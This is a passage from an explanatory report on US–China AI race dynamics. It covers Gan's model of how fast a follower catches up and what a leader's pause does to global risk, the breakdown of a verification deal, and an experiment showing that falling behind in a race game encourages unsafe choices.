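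Diffusion matters this much in the example only because it supplies 80% of the follower's progress. Gan's own figure of 81% is calculated rather than measured. It is the share that would make a six-month lag consistent with a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simpler version of the model, the same catch-up time implies a share of 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

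Parrack's figures suggest that the follower could catch up in about seven months rather than twelve. Gan assumes that the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of its compute. Parrack's estimate implies that a leading Chinese lab has about 29% of its American counterpart's compute, which by the square-root rule would let it do research about 53% as fast. Gan calculates that a follower with the same six-month lag would catch up in 7.6 months if its research capacity were 42% of the leader's, and in 6.0 months if it were 71%.

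Gan's estimates of risk rest on even more uncertain assumptions. A 12-month pause used for safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, but only if the danger from the follower's AI ends once the leader finishes developing its own. If that danger continues, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

The risk also depends on how the leader slows down. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those at least nine months old. In Gan's model, such a rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the global risk from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

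None of these calculations predicts what a leader would do with a longer lead. Gan chooses the leader's speed and works out how the follower responds. A company with 15 months to spare could pause for 15 months or use the time to get further ahead.

### Making a deal with a weaker follower

Some supporters of pacing want China to slow down as well. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that an American slowdown requires China to show restraint in return. Restricting followers could make it easier or harder for the two countries to reach such an agreement.

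In Gan's model, a weaker follower gives the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats. But that time shrinks during an agreement because both countries keep adding compute. A follower that secretly resumed development at the start would need 12 months to catch up, while one that did so after two years of compliance would need only 5.7 months. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months. That would happen sooner if the follower had more compute and relied less on diffusion.

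A follower that expects to lose has less reason to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. In Gan's model, the agreement lasts about 19 months if the leader expects 50% of the control over AI after an open race, but only about 3 months if the leader expects 60%, because the follower then gains less by complying and more by cheating.

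### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Paired participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

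The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, the estimate implies an increase to about 65%.

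Being behind also affected players' choices, though the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step ahead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%, while being one step behind would raise it to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. The pattern also depended on the player's own previous choice.

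These findings fit the idea that a longer lead makes a leader more careful, but they also suggest that restricting a follower could make the follower more reckless. The evidence is tentative because the researchers had not planned these comparisons and did not randomly assign players to be ahead or behind. The players were also individuals who risked only their own winnings, while a company that develops AI recklessly endangers other people too.
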